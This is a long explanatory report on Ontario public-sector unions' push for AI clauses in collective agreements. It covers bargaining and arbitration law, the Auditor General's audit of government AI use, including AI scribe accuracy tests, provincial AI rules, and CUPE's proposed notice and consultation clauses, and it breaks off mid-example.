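# AI safeguards in Ontario public-sector contract talks: what the unions want and how arbitrators respond

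## The October 2026 reports and how public-sector bargaining works in Ontario

Public-sector unions in Ontario, Canada, want limits on artificial intelligence (AI) in the contracts that set their members' pay and working conditions. The employers include provincial ministries, hospitals, colleges, cities and government-owned companies such as the Liquor Control Board of Ontario (LCBO), which runs the province's liquor stores. A union must negotiate these limits with the employer or, in services where the law forbids strikes, persuade an arbitrator to impose them.

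Global News brought the unions' effort to a general audience on 20 October 2026 with *Ontario public-sector unions push province for workplace AI safeguards* (2026). The next day, Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) summarised that story for HR managers and added details about an August arbitration ruling that Global News had covered.

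Both reports concern two unions. The Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU) represents more than 200,000 public-sector workers. OPSEU says their workplaces include ministries, health care, social services, prisons, schools, colleges, universities, municipalities and the LCBO. The Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE) has nearly 310,000 members in Ontario, including city staff, hospital workers and university employees.

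### What the unions have claimed

OPSEU told Global News that it is bringing language on current or potential AI use to almost every bargaining table in the province. This is the union's own account of its talks, and it does not show how many employers have accepted any wording.

JP Hornick, OPSEU's president, said that the implications of AI are becoming clearer in almost every sector where the union has members, and that OPSEU teams are working on bargaining guides for almost all of them. Hornick's three main concerns are job losses, the replacement of job functions, and employers' use of AI to monitor work. Job functions can be replaced without job losses. For example, a records clerk may keep her position while software takes over most of her work, and a clause against layoffs would not help her. Hornick also said, "We don't want to see AI rolled out without workers' voices being present."

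According to Canadian HR Reporter, CUPE has drawn up guidelines for bargaining over AI and has asked its locals to find out how AI is appearing in their workplaces, identify the risks and check their agreements for clauses on AI. The union's proposals range from a ban on collecting biometric data to a guarantee of human control over AI systems. This does not show that CUPE locals have already put AI proposals to most of their employers.

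The effort began before October. In its 2025 public guide, *Bargaining strong collective agreements for the digital age*, CUPE warned locals that no single "AI clause" would be enough and that they would have to review the whole agreement. The guide lists much the same steps as the October reports, starting with asking members whether AI is already in the workplace. OPSEU had an AI proposal before a hospital arbitration board when hearings opened in March 2026, but the board did not award it in its August decision.

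In *Artificial intelligence*, a page for members, CUPE accepts that AI systems under human control could help workers deliver good public services, but warns of harm to work quality and workers' rights if the systems go unchecked.

The two unions together represent more than half a million people in Ontario, but Canadian HR Reporter referred to unions representing "tens of thousands" of workers and to "several sets" of negotiations. Most of the unions' members work under agreements that are not yet up for renewal, so a new AI clause could reach only a minority of them this year.

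### Agreements, bargaining units and management rights

A collective agreement is a written contract between a union and an employer or group of employers. Under the *Labour Relations Act, 1995*, Ontario's main labour statute, it covers the terms of employment and each side's rights and duties. It runs for a fixed term and binds everyone in the bargaining unit, the group of employees the agreement covers. The unit excludes managers and people who handle confidential labour relations work.

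A large union therefore conducts many separate negotiations. OPSEU's hospital talks alone cover 65 units at 57 hospitals, although those hospitals negotiate jointly. The Government of Ontario's (2025) running list of settlements includes a three-year agreement between OPSEU and the LCBO, which covers about 10,200 employees and expires on 31 March 2027. It also includes four agreements between the City of Toronto and CUPE Local 79, which cover about 28,600 full-time and part-time employees and run to the end of 2028. A Toronto local that wants an AI clause has to wait for the next round unless the city agrees to reopen these agreements.

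Until then the employer relies on management rights, its power to run the workplace as it sees fit within the limits of the agreement and the law. Buying software normally falls within that power, but lawyers who advise employers take the limits seriously. Canada Employment & Human Rights Law's *AI in the Unionized Workplace* (2025) cautions that if an agreement does not expressly allow AI for a purpose such as discipline, introducing it can lead to a formal complaint that management has extended its own rights without bargaining. The employer would then have to show that it introduced the technology reasonably and that the technology does not undermine the agreement or the union's role. The reasonableness requirement is known as the KVP test, after a 1965 arbitration about rules that an employer makes on its own.

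The unions want express wording because of management rights. Without that wording, a union can still challenge a particular use of AI, but it has to argue from general principles after the system is in place.

### The duty to bargain in good faith

Either side can open a new round of bargaining by giving written notice in the 90 days before an agreement expires. According to a guide to Ontario law by the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), the parties must then meet within 15 days, unless they agree otherwise, and section 17 of the Labour Relations Act requires them to "bargain in good faith and make every reasonable effort to make a collective agreement".

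The duty governs how the parties bargain, not what they agree to. An employer must meet the union, discuss its proposal on AI and make a real attempt to reach a contract, but it can lawfully refuse the proposal if it has listened and explained its objections.

A union that thinks the other side is not bargaining seriously can complain to the Ontario Labour Relations Board, the tribunal that enforces the Act. *Unifor and its Locals 127 and 35 v Navistar Canada Inc* (2015) arose from such a complaint, in which Unifor, a large private-sector union, accused the truck maker Navistar of breaching section 17.

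The difference between refusing to agree and refusing to bargain matters for AI. In British Columbia, which has its own labour code, Crystal Braunwarth of the BC Federation of Labour told Phan Nay (2026), in *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?*, that employers were "flat out refusing to bargain AI language" because, they said, nobody knows yet what AI is and it is moving too fast. In Ontario, an employer that refused to discuss AI at all would risk a bad-faith complaint. The risk would be much lower for an employer that gave the same reasons in a genuine discussion and then rejected the clause.

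CAUT explains that once a party has given notice, a freeze prevents either side from changing wages or working conditions on its own until a strike or lock-out becomes legal (in a lock-out, the employer shuts employees out to press them to accept its terms). After that point, the employer can impose new terms unilaterally, which usually provokes a strike. The freeze preserves existing conditions, including whatever freedom the employer already had to introduce new tools, so it does not in itself stop the adoption of AI.

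### Grievance arbitration and interest arbitration

Arbitration has two quite different uses in this field, and news reports tend to call both of them simply "arbitration".

Grievance arbitration deals with an existing agreement. Section 48 of the Labour Relations Act requires every collective agreement to provide for a final and binding ruling, without a stoppage of work, on any dispute about what the agreement means or whether someone has broken it. An agreement that lacks such a provision is treated as having one.

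In interest arbitration, an arbitrator or a board of three writes the disputed terms of a new agreement after the parties have failed to settle them.

A city might start using software to rank its clerks by speed. If the collective agreement requires notice of technological change and the city gave none, the union can file a grievance, and an arbitrator will decide whether the clause covers this software and what the city must do. If the agreement has no such clause, the grievance arbitrator cannot add one. The union must propose it in the next round of bargaining and win it by agreement or, for employees whose disputes go to interest arbitration, by an award. The August 2026 hospital ruling came from interest arbitration. OPSEU was asking for new wording, and the board did not have to decide whether any hospital had broken the old wording.

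### Who may strike

Most unionized workers in Ontario may strike, but only under certain conditions. The parties must first go through conciliation, in which a government officer tries to help them settle, and no strike or lock-out may take place while an agreement is in force. The legal text *Labour Relations* traces these conditions to PC 1003, a federal wartime order on which Ontario modelled its first Labour Relations Act in 1950. Ontario's *Bill 7, Labour Relations and Employment Statute Law Amendment Act, 1995* added a compulsory strike vote, which the union must hold in the 30 days before the strike begins.

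The ban on strikes during an agreement matters for technology because employers do not schedule software purchases around bargaining. If Toronto introduced an AI system in 2027, Local 79 could file a grievance under its current contract wording, but its members could not legally strike over it.

Some public employees, such as college support staff, can strike. College support staff bargain under a separate statute, Ontario's *Colleges Collective Bargaining Act, 2008*. NUPGE, the national federation to which OPSEU belongs, put the number on strike in September 2025 at 10,000 in *Solidarity with OPSEU/SEFPO members at Ontario's colleges* (2025). OPSEU/SEFPO announced a tentative agreement on 15 October, after nearly five weeks, in its *Latest News and Press Releases* (2025). NUPGE described the dispute in terms of underfunding, mass layoffs, program closures and privatization. It did not present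 AI as a cause, though AI may have mattered to some of the strikers.

Ontario's *Crown Employees Collective Bargaining Act, 1993* restricts strikes by provincial government employees and provides for essential services agreements, which settle in advance who must keep working during a stoppage.

The Government of Ontario's *Hospital Labour Disputes Arbitration Act* (1990), or HLDAA, prohibits strikes and lock-outs at hospitals and sends any issues that conciliation has not resolved to interest arbitration. It defines "hospital" broadly, to include long-term care homes, laundries that serve only hospitals, and Canadian Blood Services, which collects and distributes donated blood. Separate laws prohibit police officers and firefighters from striking.

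Under HLDAA, each side names one member of the board, and those two choose a chair. If they cannot agree, the labour minister appoints one. The majority decides, and if there is no majority, the chair's view prevails. The parties can instead agree on a single arbitrator.

Ontario hospitals and their unions can settle contracts without an arbitrator, even though strikes are banned. The provincial list of settlements records a two-year renewal for about 4,400 CUPE members at the Ottawa Hospital in 2024 and does not mark it as arbitrated. When a dispute does go to arbitration, the award can come very late. At Ontario Shores, a mental health hospital where OPSEU represents about 1,135 employees, the award came on 16 January 2025 for an agreement that expired on 31 March 2025. If a union seeks an AI clause through arbitration, the employer may have replaced the software in question by the time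 the award is issued.

### How the right to strike affects a new clause

A college that refuses an AI clause has to weigh its objections against the risk of a work stoppage, which gives the union some leverage. That leverage is limited because strikers lose pay, and few members are likely to give up weeks of wages for a notice provision alone. The union is more likely to win the clause as part of a package with wages and job security, where the employer may concede it to get a settlement, though the union may also drop it to get a better raise.

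A hospital union cannot threaten a work stoppage. Management can refuse the clause and let the arbitration board decide, and if it expects the board to refuse too, it has little reason to offer anything. The union's case then depends more on evidence and arbitrators' criteria for new clauses than on how strongly its members feel.

Arbitration does have advantages for a union. HLDAA requires the board to decide the matters in dispute, so a hospital cannot avoid a decision on an AI proposal by holding out. A small unit whose strike would have little effect on the employer gets the same hearing as a large one, and workers don't lose pay to a strike. The board can also impose wording that management rejected. It chose not to in August, but that agreement expires on 31 March 2027, and under the general rule on notice either side can open the next round of bargaining from the end of December 2026.

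### The government's reply

Global News asked the provincial government whether the unions' concerns were justified. Torontovka's *Профсоюзы госсектора Онтарио требуют внедрить меры защиты от ИИ на рабочих местах* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the broadcaster's report, includes the response from a spokesperson for Kinga Surma, president of the Treasury Board, whose officials oversee labour relations with the province's own employees. The spokesperson said the parties should resolve issues that come up in collective bargaining through negotiation, and neither accepted nor disputed the three fears that Hornick had named.

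This reply means different things for different employers. The government is a party to the talks over ministry staff, so it was referring the question to talks in which its own negotiators take part. Cities and colleges have their own negotiators, and hospital disputes go to an arbitration board if negotiations fail.

Jamie West, labour critic for the opposition New Democratic Party, said the government was taking no urgent steps to protect workers. He called it unacceptable to throw unions and their members into chaos while they try to adapt to a fast-moving technology.

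## How Ontario's public employers use AI, and the provincial rules they follow

Ontario's public employers are known to use AI mostly to write, search or summarise text. Ministry staff have chatbots, and doctors and other clinicians can buy software that writes up their appointments. Unions also describe software that schedules and tracks workers in hospitals and cities, but there is much less public evidence for those uses.

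The fullest account is the Auditor General of Ontario's special report *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, published on 12 May 2026. The audit covered January to November 2025, so some of what it found has since changed.

### Ministries and Crown agencies

About 55,000 people work in the Ontario Public Service (OPS), which staffs the ministries. The table combines the auditor's list of key AI systems as of September 2025 with the province's published inventory.

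| System | What it does | Who uses it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat | Answers questions, drafts and summarises text, writes code | All OPS staff | Launched May 2024 |
| Copilot for Microsoft 365 | Does similar work inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams | 500 staff in a pilot | Wide release planned for December 2025 |
| REGi | Finds and counts requirements in Ontario's laws and regulations | Policy staff | Launched June 2025 |
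| AI Assistant – Social Assistance | Answers staff questions about benefit rules and procedures | More than 10,000 social assistance staff | Launched December 2025 |
| Cyber Control Tower | Answers questions about driver and vehicle transactions | ServiceOntario staff | Planned for December 2025 |
| Position Information Questionnaire | Summarises OPS employees' survey responses by type of job | Treasury Board Secretariat | Planned for October 2026 |
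| Document Verification Service | Checks identity by facial recognition | Members of the public | No launch date announced |

The social assistance chatbot comes closest to front-line casework. According to the Government of Ontario's inventory entry, an employee types the question and interprets the answer, and the tool should free workers for "higher-impact client services". The entry does not cover what happens to staffing if each caseworker handles more files.

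*Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* lists "No AI in secret" as one of three priorities. But the provincial government's inventory, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) use cases in the Ontario Public Service*, has only three entries: Copilot Chat, REGi and the social assistance chatbot. It leaves out systems still in planning, uses that are confidential for legal, security or commercial reasons, and everything in provincial agencies and the broader public sector, such as hospitals and schools. An LCBO employee who wants to know what AI their employer uses has to look for the agency's own list. These gaps help explain why CUPE has asked its locals to investigate their workplaces themselves.

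In November 2025, Global News' *Ontario Public Service has highest Copilot use in Canada* cited internal presentations showing more than 15,000 weekly users of Copilot, the approved chatbot for ministry staff. The auditor found that Copilot Chat made up only about 6% of staff use of popular generative AI websites between April and August 2025. Both figures can be true because many employees were using ChatGPT-style sites, which Global News reported the government bans for most purposes. The ministry responsible for government technology has since reported about 23,000 monthly Copilot users.

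Banning the other sites had little effect because the ministry did not block them. Some 12,000 employees visited about 400 AI-related websites in those months, and Microsoft's security software rated 244 of the sites unsafe. Only 3% of OPS staff had taken the voluntary course on responsible use. The ministry told the auditor that it has since blocked high-risk sites and is working out how to train all staff.

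Stricter enforcement could add to the unions' worries about employers monitoring staff. The security software already records which devices visit AI sites and how much text or data they send. The auditor criticised the ministry for having no controls over what employees do once they are on a site, such as uploading personal information. Such controls would protect the public's data but also give the employer a closer view of how people work.

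### AI note-taking in health care

The audit's most detailed evaluation is of AI Scribe, a program for software that records a conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the medical note. The Ministry of Health started the program and pays part of its cost. It is open to family doctors, nurse practitioners, therapists and other health professionals. Since April 2025, they have been able to buy from 20 vendors approved by Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, but they can also use other products. The audit does not show how many hospital employees use these tools, because it counted vendors rather than users.

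Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated appointments. The bidders ran their software and sent in the notes, and medical professionals compared the notes with the recordings. All 20 approved products made at least one kind of error:

- Nine invented information. Some notes recorded that the clinician had found "no masses", or proposed blood tests, when nobody in the recording had mentioned either.
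- Twelve named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six of these did so in both.

These figures count a product that got one drug wrong the same as a product that made several such mistakes, so they are not error rates. Two recordings are also too few to show how often a note would be wrong in a clinic. The evaluators did not watch the vendors produce the notes, so a vendor could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result, although the vendors signed a statement that the notes were unedited. However, the tests date from before April 2025, and current versions of the software may do better.

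Accuracy counted for only 4% of the score used to rank bidders, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. A vendor could score zero on accuracy, security and bias controls and still pass. The auditor called for minimum scores and heavier weightings. Supply Ontario agreed to minimum scores in future but rejected heavier weightings, saying bidders also had to meet mandatory requirements before the scoring began.

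The government relies on clinicians to catch mistakes. Stephen Crawford, the minister of public and business service delivery and procurement, replied that practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). Guidelines tell doctors to check the notes, but the auditor found that nobody required them to confirm in the software that they had. Supply Ontario has agreed only to study whether future contracts can include that step.

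An AI scribe replaces some of employees' writing with checking, and whether they gain depends on how much time the employer allows for the checking. Sarah Correia is director of labour relations at SEIU Healthcare, a union with 64,000 hospital workers. In *What does the economy of tomorrow require from labour today?*, a paper from GLRC, a labour research centre at York University, she calls it "a win" if an overloaded nurse no longer spends 20 minutes charting after a shift. She also asks whose licence is at risk if an algorithm wrongly tells a nurse to skip a check of vital signs.

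An unapproved tool caused a privacy breach at one hospital in September 2024. Transcription software used by a former staff member recorded patient information at a meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former employees.

### Scheduling, monitoring and automation in other workplaces

GLRC's paper is also the main source on tools that manage workers. Its researchers interviewed 27 workers and union organizers in Ontario between June 2025 and January 2026, and held a panel of organizers in March 2026. In health care, the paper reports software that calls workers in for shifts, systems that track their pace, and body cameras in emergency rooms. In municipal work, it reports automated scheduling and digital performance logs. It gives no count of employers using these tools and includes no reply from management. The researchers also argue openly against the AI industry, so their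 findings are best read as evidence of what workers have experienced, not of how common those experiences are.

Much of the reported automation at Ontario's public employers may involve no AI. A Toronto subway operator said that when Line 1 became automated, the second crew position, the guard, was eliminated. She worked for a time as a collector, at lower pay, then returned to trains to drive, watch the cameras and work the doors by herself. Toronto's public library began a trial in 2017 of branches that open without staff. A contract clause limited to "artificial intelligence" might cover neither case, although both involve technology replacing job functions, which worries OPSEU's president.

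In schools, the researchers found teachers using AI to plan lessons and worrying that it adds to their workload. *Artificial Intelligence Advisory* (Fenn, 2026), a memo to secondary school teachers and education workers from their union, warns of problems with privacy, accuracy and ethical standards. The warning concerns members' own choice to use AI, which suggests that adoption depends partly on individual teachers and not just on school boards. AI use in colleges is even harder to assess because the inventory excludes them, the audit did not examine them, and GLRC does not separate them from schools.

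### The provincial directive

The Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive* took effect on 1 December 2024. It is an internal order from the Management Board of Cabinet, a committee of ministers, and binds ministries and provincial agencies. It does not cover hospitals, colleges, school boards or municipalities, though the province suggests that they use it as a model. The Hamilton Police Service Board, for instance, cites the directive in its own AI policy.

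Before using AI in a policy, program or service, a ministry must write down the problem it is trying to solve and decide whether AI is justified. It then identifies the risks, rates how serious they are, applies controls in proportion to that rating, and keeps the assessment up to date. Agencies follow the same steps and set up their own approval process.

Ministries must also report their uses of AI and the risks each year to Crawford's ministry, which works with them to publish the inventory. A ministry or agency must disclose when members of the public deal directly with an AI system, or when AI plays a part in a decision that directly affects them, and must give people a way to ask about it. People can seek a review or appeal of the decision only where another law already allows it.

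The government enforces the directive internally. Deputy ministers and agency heads must ensure that their organizations comply, and two committees of officials vet ministry projects before launch. The government's chief information security officer can stop an activity that poses an imminent and significant security risk, and the Management Board can grant exemptions. The directive sets no penalties and gives no outside regulator a role, so the main independent check is the Auditor General, who can only recommend changes.

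The directive's supporting rules call for AI products to be tested on people who are representative of the population. In a 2022 report on the facial recognition service, a vendor described its test group of 214 people as "too small" and not diverse enough. The audit found that the ministry had not challenged the report and had no plan for better testing. Officials have since told the auditor that they are testing with more diverse users and offering in-person service as an alternative. The auditor also found that the government had not decided who would track AI projects after the first committee endorsed them.

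Officials must review the directive at least every two years, which makes the first review due this month, December 2026.

### The 2024 statute

Bill 194, the *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024*, amended Ontario's freedom of information law and created a new statute, the *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024*. The new Act could reach much further than the directive because its definition of a public sector entity covers school boards, children's aid societies, and bodies under the provincial and municipal freedom of information laws, including hospitals, universities, colleges and cities.

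The Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025) brought sections 1 to 16 into force on 29 January 2025. In practice, the AI rules bind nobody yet, because the duties in sections 5 and 6 apply only to "prescribed" organizations, meaning those named in a regulation, and only in circumstances that a regulation sets out.

No such regulation existed when Hicks Morley's *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026) reviewed the Act in March. The law firm was writing about two other regulations, which took effect on 1 July 2026. Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act*, the province's guide to the new requirements, describes them:

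- O. Reg. 51/26 deals with cyber security. It requires most public hospitals, as well as colleges, universities, school boards and children's aid societies, to assess their defences every two years and report critical incidents within 72 hours. It does not cover municipalities.
- O. Reg. 52/26 applies only to school boards, which must give written notice when they share a student's personal digital information with an outside software provider.

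Neither regulates an employer's use of AI. In September 2026, the OECD's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, still described the AI part of the Act as a definition and powers to make regulations. The Government of Ontario's *Using AI to better serve people in Ontario* says the province is considering "potential requirements for the broader public sector" but gives no date.

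In January 2026 the Information and Privacy Commissioner and the Ontario Human Rights Commission tried to fill the gap by issuing joint principles for organizations that use AI. Teresa Scassa, the law professor who chairs the province's AI expert group, links the gap to the government's delay in developing its rules for the public sector. She notes that the principles are addressed to the broader public sector as well as the government. The principles are not binding, but the two regulators intend to judge organizations' AI systems by them, according to *AI Governance Reimagined*, an analysis by the law firm Lerners. A hospital that ignored them could therefore be in a weaker position if a patient or employee complained about privacy or discrimination.

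### What the rules offer employees and unions

The directive gives ministry employees slightly more than any AI rule now in force gives hospital or city employees. Its principles say that public servants, like the public, should receive information about how AI is used and have a "readily available process" for raising concerns. The detailed requirements do not implement these principles, since they create a channel for questions only from the public. The requirements also do not mention unions or set a notice period before a system starts. The inventory omits planned systems, so employees who rely on it will learn about a system only after it launches.

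The directive also does not require ministries to consult staff. It asks them to consider people affected by an AI system's results, which could include staff. A careful manager might consult staff for that reason, but a union could not insist on it. The risk rules do not require ministries to assess the effect on jobs or workloads either.

The provincial rules also leave a gap on employee monitoring. If a ministry used AI to rank its clerks by speed, it might have to assess the risks, because the directive covers the government's own IT systems. It would not have to disclose the ranking under the rule on decisions that affect the public, since the clerks are affected as employees. Ontario has a separate requirement to disclose AI in job advertisements, but Policy Options (2026) observed that it covers hiring and leaves out AI that assigns work, measures performance or triggers discipline.

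The new Act would provide little remedy even with AI regulations in place. Section 12 prevents people from using the Act to establish a private duty of care, which makes it harder for an injured person to sue for negligence. Under section 13, a breach does not affect the validity of a decision. If a hospital relied on a prohibited AI tool to discipline a technician, the breach alone would not overturn the discipline, and the union would have to file a grievance under the collective agreement. The union might still cite the breach, or a ministry's failure to follow the directive, as evidence that management had acted unreasonably.

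Cabinet could nonetheless meet some of CUPE's demands without a vote in the legislature, because the Act lets it prohibit particular uses of AI and require human oversight by regulation. According to Canadian HR Reporter, CUPE wants employers barred from using emotional or facial recognition tools. A regulation could apply that ban, and the human control CUPE also seeks, to hospitals and cities as well as ministries. It could not easily replace a contract clause on notice to the union, because the Act's disclosure powers were written mainly to inform the public. The government has not yet announced any prohibited uses, and the auditor criticised its AI strategy for this omission.

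### The government's case for AI

The Treasury Board Secretariat defends AI as a way to modernise and improve work. According to Torontovka's account of the October report, the Secretariat said that the Ontario Public Service uses AI to encourage innovation while making sure that the technology is safe and serves residents and businesses.

Crawford told Global News in November 2025 that he understood the average public servant was saving almost three hours a week with AI. Asked about jobs, he said, "There will be job transformation, people are going to move into more productive roles," and added that he did not foresee job losses. Government documents listed media monitoring and drafting news releases as good uses of AI. They also outlined a plan to move from pilots to purpose-built tools, and then to AI "at scale". According to one document, the government hoped the purpose-built tools would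 raise productivity by 20%.

Crawford gave no study to support the three hours, and the auditor found that the ministry tracked how many people used Copilot but set no targets. If all 55,000 employees saved three hours a week, the total would be 165,000 hours a week. The government could use that time to shorten queues, or it could reduce staff without layoffs by leaving vacancies unfilled. The minister's statement favours the first option but does not commit the government to it, and a union that wants a commitment has to get it in the collective agreement.

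Some evidence supports the claim of safe use. Ontario adopted an AI strategy before most other provinces, its directive requires risk assessments, and Copilot Chat keeps data inside the government's secure system when staff open it through their work accounts. But the audit found that written safeguards had often not been put into practice. Crawford's ministry accepted all five recommendations addressed to it and reported progress on several, but the auditor has not verified that progress. Her office follows up on its recommendations after two years and again after five (C.D. Howe Institute, 2026), so the first follow-up should come in 2028, after OPSEU's current hospital agreement has expired.

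## Clauses that require notice and consultation before AI is introduced

CUPE advises against relying on a single "AI clause." New software can affect workload, privacy, safety, training and pay, which collective agreements usually cover in separate articles. CUPE's 2025 bargaining guide therefore gives locals three steps: scan the workplace, review the agreement, and choose new language to deal with the risks.

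The public guide is a ten-page checklist that describes what each clause should achieve but mostly leaves out the wording, so two locals that follow it could end up with quite different rights. Locals have to ask their national representative for a more detailed guide.

### The workplace scan

CUPE gives members nine yes-or-no questions for the first step. Some are about software that workers can see, such as chatbots or a computer system that sets their schedules. Another is whether members have had to proofread a text more than once, with small changes in the language each time, which can be a sign that they are training an AI system. CUPE's *Understanding artificial intelligence*, a guide for members, describes a closed captioner who corrected an AI system's mistakes without knowing that the corrections were training it.

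Other questions cover data collection rather than AI itself, such as whether members' work vehicles have GPS tracking and whether they have to log their performance in a computer program. An employer can feed GPS data into an AI system. According to CUPE, municipalities use software that combines past vehicle movements, braking habits and residents' complaints with live traffic and weather data to set routes for garbage collection and snow removal. A "yes" to the GPS question gives the local a reason to ask the city where the data goes.

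A "yes" to any of the nine questions means only that AI may be present, since a computer system that sets schedules might just follow fixed rules written years ago. Answering "no" to all nine is even weaker evidence that AI is absent, because members can report only what they notice. They are unlikely to know about software that screens job applications or a new feature in a machine that looks the same as before.

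### How a technological change clause works

The second step, reviewing the agreement, will often lead a local to its technological change clause, which sets out what the employer must do when new technology affects employees. This clause is Article 12 in OPSEU's hospital agreement. OPSEU and Hawkesbury and District General Hospital's *Collective Agreement* (2026) is a copy of the version that expired in March 2025, but the arbitration board left Article 12 unchanged in August.

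Article 12 requires the hospital to notify the union only of technological changes that it "has decided to introduce" and that will "significantly change the status of employees". The hospital must give this notice in advance only "so far as is practicable".

Article 12 does not define technological change, so AI software can qualify, but the article applies only if the software has a significant effect on employees' status. A layoff would clearly meet that test, and a move to a lower-paid job probably would. If a program took over a third of a technologist's tasks but she kept her title, hours and pay, the hospital could argue that her status had not changed.

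The article requires notice only once a hospital has "decided," so the hospital can compare products and perhaps even run a trial before telling the union. The union may therefore hear about a system only after management has made the main choice. The article also leaves out casual part-time employees.

Some clauses have a narrower trigger. An Alberta agreement of the health workers' union HSAA requires notice only if the change "will displace Employees". Others go further than OPSEU's. *Technological or procedural changes*, Law Insider's online collection of clauses from unnamed workplaces, includes one that requires a meeting at least 30 days before the employer introduces equipment or procedures that "might result in displacement". The employer therefore cannot delay the meeting until it is sure that jobs will be lost.

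Article 12 sets no minimum notice period and does not list the information that the hospital must provide. Ontario hospitals do have more exact duties when they contract out work. An agreement published by CUPE Local 5001 (2026) covers full-time clerical staff at Toronto Western Hospital. It lets the hospital contract out work, even if this causes layoffs, when the contractor agrees to hire the displaced employees and honour the collective agreement. The hospital must then:

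- give the union five months' written notice;
- meet the union within ten working days of that notice;
- identify the work affected, the reasons for the decision and the contractor;
- provide all pertinent information, including costs.

Hospitals can therefore follow precise notice rules. An employer could reply that contracting out is a single event with a clear date, while software changes all the time.

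Precise rules are also easier to enforce. The *Job Security Handbook* (2023) from OCHU/CUPE, CUPE's hospital council, explains the five months' notice that hospitals owe before long-term layoffs. One hospital told the union that it would eliminate housekeeping positions as they became vacant, but did not say which positions or when. An arbitrator found the notice deficient. A hospital that gives notice late must pay for the part of the five months it missed. Under the wording "so far as is practicable", an arbitrator has no fixed notice period to work from, and the union would first have to show that the hospital could have given notice earlier.

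After giving notice under Article 12, the hospital must talk with the union about the effects on employment status and consider practical ways to reduce any harm. It does not have to adopt any of them, and the article sets no deadline for the discussion. The union can also raise the matter at the labour-management committee, which has equal numbers from each side and normally meets every two months. Either side can request a meeting by writing at least 14 days ahead.

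If the hospital gives no notice or refuses to discuss the change, the union can file a grievance. The arbitrator can rule on whether the hospital broke Article 12, but the article provides no basis for deciding whether the hospital should use the technology at all. Time limits can also be a problem. In its members' guide to a separate central hospital agreement, last updated in 2023, CUPE (2015) explains that the union has 14 days to file a policy grievance, a complaint on behalf of the whole union. A local that discovers new software months after its launch may have to ask the arbitrator to extend the deadline before it can argue its case.

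A hospital that follows the technological change article can still break another part of the agreement. CUPE cites a hospital that laid off its medical transcriptionists and gave the work to a company with new transcription software. The arbitrator accepted that this might be a technological change but ruled that the hospital had broken the agreement's limits on contracting out. The case supports CUPE's advice to review the whole agreement.

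Under Article 12, employees who need new or greater skills can also get up to six months of training with no cut in pay, and the hospital covers tuition and travel. This helps people who will operate the new system, but not those whose work becomes simpler or disappears.

The article does not protect pay after the training ends. Under the agreement's layoff rules, an employee who uses seniority to move into a lower-paid job goes onto that job's pay scale. An HSAA clause keeps a displaced employee's old rate for 12 months after the technological change, then moves the employee to the lower range. CUPE wants locals to negotiate a guarantee that affected employees will not lose any earnings.

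### What CUPE would change

CUPE would start with a definition that covers an "update or change in deployment" of technology as well as the introduction of new technology, and that explicitly includes digital systems. "Update" would cover a new version of software the employer already uses, and "change in deployment" would cover existing software used for a new purpose, such as when a hospital starts using door-card records to check attendance.

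CUPE's definition does not mention AI, so a local using it would not have to prove that a product counts as AI. That helps answer the objection from British Columbia employers, reported by Phan Nay, that nobody knows yet what AI is. The definition could also cover automation that may involve no AI, such as Toronto's one-person subway trains.

The checklist does not say whether an update must also affect employees before the employer has to give notice. A local's answer would largely determine how many notices the employer has to send.

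CUPE also wants longer notice, more information, deadlines for meetings and a right to refer disputes to arbitration. Unions can already take breaches of an agreement to arbitration, so this right would add most if it let the arbitrator settle matters the two sides could not agree on, such as how much training to provide.

Three further proposals would give the union information and a place to discuss it even when no single change sets off the notice clause.

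The employer would give the union an annual list of the digital technology it uses and the personal data it collects. This would make up for the main weakness of the workplace scan, which is that members cannot see some of the systems the employer knows about. A system launched just after one list came out might not appear until the next, nearly a year later, so CUPE also asks for advance notice.

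CUPE wants a joint union-employer committee to monitor the introduction and use of technology and make recommendations. The committee would consider workload, the intensity and variety of work, and training needs. The checklist does not give the committee the power to block a system.

Even an advisory committee can create duties that a union can enforce. CUPE's central hospital agreement requires a redeployment committee within two weeks of a layoff notice. The hospital must give the committee all pertinent staffing and financial information, and committee members present the chief executive and the board of directors with alternatives to staffing cuts. OCHU/CUPE says an arbitrator may award damages for the lost opportunity to discuss alternatives if the hospital never convenes the committee. A clause creating a technology committee would be easier to enforce if it likewise specified when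 the committee must meet and what information the employer must give it.

**Impact assessments.** The employer would have to complete one before it introduces a technology or a new use of data, and again every year. CUPE wants each assessment to explain:

- how the employer will use the technology or data, and for what purpose;
- whether the employer could achieve that purpose another way;
- what the risks are and how the employer will deal with them;
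- which person or department is responsible;
- where the employer stores the data, how long it keeps the data and how it will destroy it.

Neither CUPE's list nor the risk rules in Ontario's AI directive explicitly mention effects on jobs or workloads. A local that wants every assessment to cover these effects would be safer adding them to the clause.

CUPE proposes a separate health and safety risk assessment, which the employer would carry out with the joint health and safety committee. The assessment would cover physical, psychological and social risks.

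Unlike most of these measures, the guide's clause on discrimination would let a union stop a system. If the union suspects systemic bias, it can file a grievance, and the employer must immediately stop using the technology until an arbitrator finds it is not discriminatory. An employer would have strong reasons to resist this wording, because suspicion alone could shut down a system that patients or the public rely on.

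### An invented example: an AI feature on a laboratory analyser

In this invented example, a hospital laboratory has six technologists, who sort blood cells by type from photographs taken by an analyser. In January the analyser's manufacturer announces a software update with an AI feature that will sort most of the cells and pass the doubtful ones to a technologist. In February the laboratory manager decides to install it, and the feature goes live on 1 March.

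Nobody loses their job, hours or pay. The technologists now spend less time sorting, but they are responsible for results they did not produce. In October one of them retires and the hospital eliminates her position.

| Type of clause | When it applies | What the hospital must do |
|---|---|---|
| Older clause, for changes that will displace employees | Probably never | Nothing, unless it displaces someone because of the update |
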